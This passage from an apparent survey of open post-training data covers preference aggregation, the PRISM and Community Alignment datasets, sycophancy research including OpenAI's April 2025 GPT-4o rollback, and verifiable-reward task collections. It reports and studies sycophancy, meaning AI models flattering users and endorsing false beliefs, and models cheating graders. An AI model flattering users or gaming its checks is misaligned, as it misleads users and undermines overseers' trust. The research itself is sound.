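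Reinforcement learning can remove the minority's preferred answer even without that step. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the exact solution to the training objective favours A by $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1, so the policy writes A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Writing B more often wouldn't help much, because the model would often give it to people who prefer A. With a 60–40 mix, 52% of answers match the reader's preference ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with 60% if the model always writes A. Doing better requires information about who prefers what, which pooled labels omit.

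With more than two answers, the majority can lose as well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A averages 60%. B averages 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

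Comparisons also omit how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If leaving it out benefits each of the 80% who don't need it by 1 point and harms each of the other 20% by 10 points, the average student ends up 1.2 points worse off, but the data shows only that a large majority prefers leaving it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a training method delivers.

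### The case for publishing every label

Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several judgements per pair, and found opposing preferences, at least one of them more than slight, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, the most common cause was a difference in length. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, and neither choice is a mistake.

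In these experiments, standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label, which in theory should give disputed pairs a smaller gap in scores. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying disputed pairs.

The study depended on individual labels that HelpSteer2's creators had not originally published but released for the study. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, want publishing individual labels to become normal practice. These labels let other researchers investigate why people disagreed and train models that represent the disagreement. Xu and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell a careless label from a sincere minority view. That difficulty is a reason to publish the labels, since a dataset's creators may misjudge which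 ones are careless, and nobody can check a label they have deleted. Xu and colleagues also suggest that when a single decision is required, AI systems record the competing views alongside it, as courts record dissenting opinions with a binding ruling.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and their reasons

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first answered a survey about their background, their values and how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community.

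Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations. Each rating is linked to a participant code and that person's survey responses.

People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people of different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions, such as whether God exists, and disagreed about the answers.

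Model rankings depended on both the subject and the participants. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 participants also varied a good deal.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. In the American sample, which matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others rated poorly. Groups of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole better than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but suited people who were not white less well. When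 the most popular model appeared with three others, it was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned to try assistants trained on their data, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*. In a blind test, they chose among first answers from four assistants:

| Assistant | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM and adapted to the participant's own ratings | 31.8% |
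| Trained on everyone's ratings pooled together | 28.5% |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% |
| Llama given a written profile of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from the pooled data, which suggests that pooling a varied group does less harm than the theory might imply. However, a typical PRISM participant had judged only 19 sets of answers, which is not much data for learning one person's taste. Participants also liked longer answers, and both trained assistants wrote them. Personal taste remains hard to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models struggle to pick which of two answers suits a particular user when both are equally good in general.

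On the return visit, participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% still agreed with it. Records of what people want may therefore stay useful longer than comparisons between old models' answers.

### When all the answers are alike

A preference dataset can miss what a minority wants if none of the responses people choose from offer it. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four answers are secular, their choice reveals nothing about that wish. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Before collecting Community Alignment for Meta, they tested how often the problem arises.

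The Community Alignment project began with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had selected the other three to cover both ends and the middle of a scale of values. They concentrated on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

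People varied widely within each country, but the five countries were similar overall. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. When answering in English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values, as did only 41% of the people.

The 41% doesn't mean that everyone else dislikes what the models write. It excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which participants picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Each person also saw only about seven requests per scale, and fewer counted after those exclusions, so chance alone would make people's scores vary more than the models' scores, which were averaged over all the requests.

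The evidence about the answers themselves is stronger. Developers usually get answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times with some randomness. When the researchers sampled four answers this way, an average of 15% of sets across models included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When they instead asked each model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without saying which values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

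To find out whether the variety helps training, they prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts. GPT-4o played a user with a single fixed value, for instance by always preferring the more traditional answer. The researchers trained models on these choices, then asked GPT-4o how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original. A score of 50% means no change. These are the results for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B:

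| Value to learn | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, deliberately varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models helped with two of the values, but asking one model for varied answers helped far more. Across four training methods and two model sizes, the varied answers beat PRISM's in 31 of 32 cases. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, a claim that is too strong given scores of 56% and 62%. GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the grades, with no people involved, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference more easily from varied answers, but not that users would like the resulting assistant.

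### Community Alignment

Meta collected Community Alignment in two waves in 2025, in the same five countries as the survey. It told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At each turn, they chose among four answers. Meta supplied the prompts at first, and then the annotators wrote their own.

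| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

These counts treat each choice from a set of answers as one comparison. But choosing one answer from four means preferring it to each of the other three, so each choice yields three preference pairs, and Community Alignment contains about 700,000 pairs. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can directly measure how their opinions differed. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

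Meta wanted its annotators to mirror each country's users of generative AI, but fell well short. In India, 69% of them were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so the data excludes people who don't speak English, even though most of it is in other languages. Meta used the second wave to recruit groups the first had missed. It also selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but could not balance it on education.

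In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on the English comparisons. The models were much worse at predicting the choices of annotators who were not in the training data and had no more than a secondary education. These annotators discussed similar topics to the others and spoke English about as well, but almost all had joined in the second wave. The difference may come from how Meta recruited that wave rather than from what less educated people prefer.

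### Choosing whose judgement counts

About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's comparisons, and most of OpenAssistant's surveyed volunteers were young men. Later developers can't rebalance either group because they lack the necessary records. With PRISM or Community Alignment, they can depart from Meta's idea of a fair sample by giving older women's preferences more weight, training a separate model for India, or looking for answers that the least satisfied group can accept.

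But they can only choose among the people who took part. In Community Alignment's balanced French subset, about 19 of the 225 people had no more than a secondary education. Giving them more weight would make a few individuals represent millions. PRISM covers more countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% of its participants are white and over 40% come from the United States or Britain. Both datasets also exclude people who don't do paid tasks online.

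Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset, PLURAL, from a survey with nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries, into about 500,000 artificial preference pairs. Training on these pairs moved a model closer to the cultural profile of each of the five countries tested. Training on Community Alignment produced a moderate gain for India and none for Brazil. This test favours PLURAL, because it compares models with national averages and ignores the differences within countries that Community Alignment records. Even so, the models trained on PLURAL for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries' profiles.

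The details that make rebalancing possible can also be used to identify participants. PRISM links conversations about religion and politics to a participant's age, ethnicity, faith and country. The follow-up two years later added a second set of answers, with the participants' consent. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for personal information and forbade users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Removing the profiles would protect participants better, but users of the data could then no longer tell whose preferences it records.

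Even complete and perfectly safe records would not settle how to combine conflicting preferences. In the Pell Grant example, a majority vote leaves the information out, while maximizing the average benefit keeps it in. Adapting the assistant to each country raises a different problem, because some survey respondents believe men have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL includes preference pairs that support this view. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether an assistant trained on such pairs would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias, but they leave the decision to others.

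## Sycophancy: tracing a fault to preference data

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Human feedback is an obvious possible cause, because people may rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them. One argument for open data is that outsiders can trace faults like this to the judgements that caused them, and researchers have tried this most thoroughly with sycophancy.

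### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

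OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

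A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the same user ratings, it scores 0.1 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the standard training objective, the first weighting makes flattery about seven times less likely relative to honesty, and the second makes it nearly three times more likely.

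OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if those ratings favour flattery, the trial results will too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update because it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns.

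OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders could check almost none of it because OpenAI published no ratings, no weights and no results from versions trained without one of the changes. They couldn't measure how often users rewarded flattery, or find out whether the model would have become sycophantic without the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky" in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

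Blaming human preferences for a sycophantic assistant requires evidence that annotators preferred agreeable answers, that a reward model learned this preference, and that training passed it on to the assistant. Anyone can examine the annotators' choices in an open dataset, but testing the other two claims requires experiments on models.

### What Anthropic's annotators preferred

The best-known early analysis came from Anthropic itself. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the annotator's choice:

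$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56%.

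A preference that small can still grow in training, as a 60–40 split among annotators does. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts out agreeing with the user half the time would end up agreeing 92% of the time if nothing else affected the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses such amplification formally. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, the direction of change depends on how agreement and reward vary together among the starting model's answers. For a small amount of training, this works out as

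$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for answers that agree and answers that don't. Those averages cover answers the starting model would write, which may differ from the ones in the dataset. A preference for agreement in HH-RLHF therefore doesn't settle what happens to another model.

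Sharma and colleagues optimized against the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF, with mixed results. As reinforcement learning went on, the policy tailored its feedback more to whether users said they liked a text, and it more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older Claude, mistakes about poems became less common, and so did answers that gave in to a user's wrong guess. The policy was also already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

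The reward model clearly favoured sycophancy in some cases. The team assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA and a podcast and the rest generated with GPT-4, and had the reward model compare answers to users who believed them. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. This was close to a worst case, because the researchers selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

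These experiments show that a reward model can pass sycophancy on to a policy, but not that the HH-RLHF labels were the source. The reward model had also learned from other judgements, some made by AI, and the team did not train a second reward model without the suspect pairs. Anyone can repeat the analysis of the comparisons, but only Anthropic has the Claude 2 reward model.

### When agreement is a mistake

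An answer that matches the user's beliefs may be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged the user's claims as well as the answers in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Meta's own Community Alignment, and kept those where the user made at least one claim. This left 41,787 examples: 18,064 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, whose four-way choices the team split into pairs.

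The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview first labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreement: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying question, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one. For example, one user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" is inappropriate agreement, even if it never says that vaccines cause autism.

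The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. Each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of a given feature, minus the share in which it had less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
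| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreement | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable. Arena's voters avoided unwarranted corrections more strongly than they favoured unwarranted agreement, and the gap for valid factual claims was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena.

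Some cases were worse than average. When Arena users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But Arena users who seemed open to criticism slightly preferred answers that challenged their invalid claims. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so chance could move a gap by more than 10 points.

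Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair description of the annotators, but the datasets could still encourage flattery. A reward model isn't given the validity labels, so it could learn from many cases of deserved agreement to favor agreement even when users are wrong, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

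They suggest that Community Alignment's broader pool of annotators and more varied answers may explain its small gap. The dataset's answers came from a single model, which may be why 70% of pairs tied. For invalid factual claims, its American annotators preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points, though in only 375 pairs.

The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test answers. However, the judges were three of the researchers, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes studies of sycophancy for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Two other AI graders agreed with the first on only 71% and 78% of inappropriate-agreement labels. All three graders' labels showed a positive gap in agreement in every dataset, so the gap's direction is more certain than its size.

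### Judges, profiles and trained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI feedback in their training experiment, not the human labels they had audited. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with a language model scoring its answers according to a written rubric. Each rubric either emphasized a value, such as empathy or supportiveness, or prioritized its opposite. None mentioned sycophancy, but the one for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated users' views.

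After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps. This is good evidence that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic by accident. But the team picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

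In the last experiment, which involved no training, the team gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages from fictional users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and it means part of the fault can arise after training, where no audit of preference data would find it. However, none of the messages contained a valid claim, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

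### Finding preferences without naming them first

An audit for sycophancy measures only that trait. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured a longer list of personality traits and found that politeness helped an answer win in PRISM but hardly helped in Arena's votes. With this approach, researchers still have to think of each trait in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the traits from the data.

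Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because it can use so few, each feature tends to capture one recognizable kind of difference, such as emojis or refusals. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. Another model checks the description on new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit.

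To find out which features people preferred, they fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in length, so that a feature gets no credit merely for making answers longer. Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power that a reward model had beyond guessing.

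Several of the preferences were ones few developers would want. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning in Arena by 31 points, often when the other answer contained unsafe material. Annotators for HH-RLHF disliked expressions of uncertainty (−14 points), and those for Community Alignment liked optimistic answers that left out criticism (+12).

Community Alignment's annotators strongly disliked answers about sustainability (−34). Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the dislike may not reflect a political preference, as it first appears to. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject even when it is relevant.

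The method is poorly suited to the kind of sycophancy that Meta's team measured. It analyzes the answers without the user's prompt, and the researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers. It can detect a rosy tone, but it would have difficulty detecting when an answer endorses something false.

Where it did work, the team tested the cause directly by swapping the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and its other scores barely changed. Since only the labels differed, the original votes must have caused much of the reward model's tendency to favour unsafe answers. Relabelling didn't remove that tendency, as the model still got more than half the questions wrong. The team didn't train an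 assistant with the corrected reward model or try the same repair on sycophancy.

### Removing the suspects

Ai2's open models allow a more complete test because both their preference data and the models from before and after each training stage are public. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy in Olmo 3 emerged at the DPO stage. The study used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the preference pairs most likely to be responsible. Removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same technique worked on other unwanted behaviours. Six related methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

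They attribute the habit to the model that wrote the preferred answers, and suggest it can pass to the new model through pairs that look neutral. Much of Olmo 3's data simply pairs a large Qwen model's answer, marked as preferred, with a small one's. If every pair carries a faint trace of the larger model's character, there are no individual bad records to find. Training on the most sycophantic pairs from this kind of data didn't produce a meaningfully more sycophantic model either. Training on the most sycophantic pairs from an older collection of ordinary preference data did, so reading individual comparisons can work when the preference lies in particular judgements.

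Sycophancy can start before a model is trained on preference data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families at different stages of training. When a prompt included someone's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards it, and they shifted further if the person was a professor than if they were an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the tendency to give way to this challenge appeared only after post-training.

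In Tülu 3, sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the model had seen any comparisons, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training data caused either pattern, but the data and the intermediate models are public, so another group could retrain Tülu 3 with different demonstrations to test whether they were the cause. The equivalent experiment for GPT-4o would be to repeat the April update without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI could publish the result without releasing any user's ratings.

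## Open task collections for reinforcement learning

The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's April 2025 update rewarded whatever users liked. For a request such as fixing a bug, a developer can instead run the repaired program and reward the model only if it works. Much of post-training has shifted to such verifiable rewards since 2024. This training requires task collections, which contain problems, environments to attempt them in, and graders that score each attempt, rather than comparison datasets, which contain judgements about finished answers.

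### How a model learns from checked results

According to Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), the Tülu 3 team coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the last stage of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check. The model attempts one task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the same environment. An attempt usually scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training then favours what the model did in attempts that scored above the group's average, much like the RLOO method NVIDIA used with its reward models.

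If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A model with a 2% success rate on a task has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment makers for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that buyers use a similar rule of thumb. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

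Tasks stay useful longer than comparisons do because they contain no model responses that can become outdated. Each new model makes its own attempts, and the grader scores those. The training data is therefore on-policy no matter who released the task, which removes the main technical weakness of open preference data. Private buyers benefit in the same way. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train agents on, and that these one-time purchases can be reused for later models. Tasks stop being useful only when models get too good at them.

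### Where people still judge

Software engineers build the environments, but Kourabi and Patel describe doctors, lawyers and finance professionals designing the tasks, writing the expected solutions and specifying what earns a reward. Where no single answer is right, these experts often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, which a language model uses for grading. Sometimes the experts do the grading themselves.

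Graders also need checking, and they rarely work the first time. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from cheating. A vendor can check that a hard task is possible by asking another expert to solve it without seeing the reference solution. One founder said that managing experts is harder than finding them. A researcher at a newer AI company said it was hard to make sure contractors weren't just using language models.

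A badly chosen grader can reward progress on the wrong thing. PyTorchKR's *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026) gives an example from the developers of OpenEnv, an open-source framework for environments. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. Its score for the bicycle's structure rose, but it never drew the bird.

Much of what people want from an assistant has no reliable check. Tests can show that a program works, but programs that pass the same tests may differ in how easy they are to maintain. Office work is even harder to check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) mentions memos on companies a client might buy and chronologies of lawsuits, where quality "often turns on judgment and taste". The company designed a separate reward for each task of this kind. Training on these tasks raised an open model's score by an average of 4.1 points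 on six tests of professional work.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to such work, but they bring back the AI judge and its biases about length and formatting. Someone still has to check whether the judge's verdicts match what people want, and the obvious way is to ask people to compare answers. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 professional tasks, experts choose between a model's work and another expert's. Tone, tact and humour are also hard to put in a rubric. Two replies to someone who has just lost a job could meet the same requirements and still differ in ways the reader would care about. Preference data therefore remains useful for such qualities, even in training that relies mainly on verifiable rewards.

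### Hall's argument

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that open developers have no public stock of tasks comparable to the text they use for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People had already put that text online for their own reasons. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds about 10 petabytes and supplied roughly 60% of GPT-3's training data. But people seldom record their work in a way that lets someone else attempt it from the same starting point. Hall compares the problem to writing down an oral story, which makes the story repeatable but preserves only one version of it.

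A developer needs four things to turn work into a repeatable task. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, shows where each can come from.

| Part | What it provides | Source in SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| World | The starting situation | A project's code at one moment, with the other software it needs |
| Intent | What someone wants done | A user's report of a bug or missing feature |
| Tools | Ways to act | The command line, compiler and other programming tools |
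| Grader | A way to score the result | Tests that programmers changed along with the fix |

Software is the exception to the shortage because programmers already save old versions of their code, describe the changes they want and write tests. Even so, most of their records can't be made into tasks. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407, about one in eight, had been accepted, were linked to a report of the problem that could define the task, and changed a test that could grade a solution.

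The team then tried to run the 11,407 candidates, and about 80% failed. Sometimes nobody could reconstruct the software as it was at the time, and sometimes the code crashed for obscure reasons. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

Many SWE-bench tasks were still faulty. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them, and the developers flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI published 500 that passed the review, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken too. SWE-rebench, a similar project that automated the search, got 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, a yield of 4.7%, according to Kourabi and Patel.

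Cleaning web text means removing junk, but the information missing from an old pull request may never have been written down. Hall therefore thinks making tasks is more like manufacturing than curation. That part of the argument is convincing, but the essay's title goes too far, because anyone could already download several hundred thousand manufactured tasks when the essay appeared in October.

There may also be more raw material than Hall suggests. AI agents leave detailed logs of the commands they run and the files they change. *Terminal-Universe* (Liu, 2026) describes working backwards from public logs to restore each file as it was before the agent changed it, then having another agent fill in whatever is missing. This produced 37,300 environments. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on data from them raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 11.9 points.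 The method requires published logs of agents working in a field, so it can't yet produce many environments for medicine or law.

### The public supply

The largest public collection so far comes from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and training services. Its paper *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how the company combined 23 existing sets in July 2026. Together they contain about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 28,600 command-line tasks and 137,600 web research questions, roughly 365,000 in total. Training one model on several of these sets used to take a good deal of engineering, because each had its own file formats and grading scripts. All 23 now run through the same interface.

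Not all of the 365,000 tasks are suitable for training. About 6,000 belong to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers need to keep for testing. The total also includes tasks that failed Prime Intellect's own checks.

There are two of these checks, and neither needs an AI model. In one, a program applies the reference solution and confirms that the task's tests pass. If they fail, the task would punish a model for a correct answer. In the other, the program changes nothing and confirms that the tests fail. If they pass, the task would reward a model for doing nothing. Prime Intellect repeated failed runs of the reference solution up to ten times, to separate tasks that were always broken from those that failed only now and then. These are its results for five sets:

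| Set | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real data) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Prime Intellect removed almost half the tasks in the five sets combined. Most of the 56 it removed from R2E-Gym depended on a network connection or precise timing. SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 programming languages, and Prime Intellect dropped some of them entirely because so many of their environments were broken. The company published a list of everything it removed, so others can dispute its decisions. It has not yet checked every set in the collection.

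Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, a website it opened in August 2025 where anyone can share environments. By June 2026 it had more than 2,500 of them from over 400 contributors, as Prime Intellect (2026) announced on joining a coalition around NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They range from mathematics and cybersecurity to simulated robots. (An environment can hold one task or thousands, so this number can't be compared with the 365,000.)

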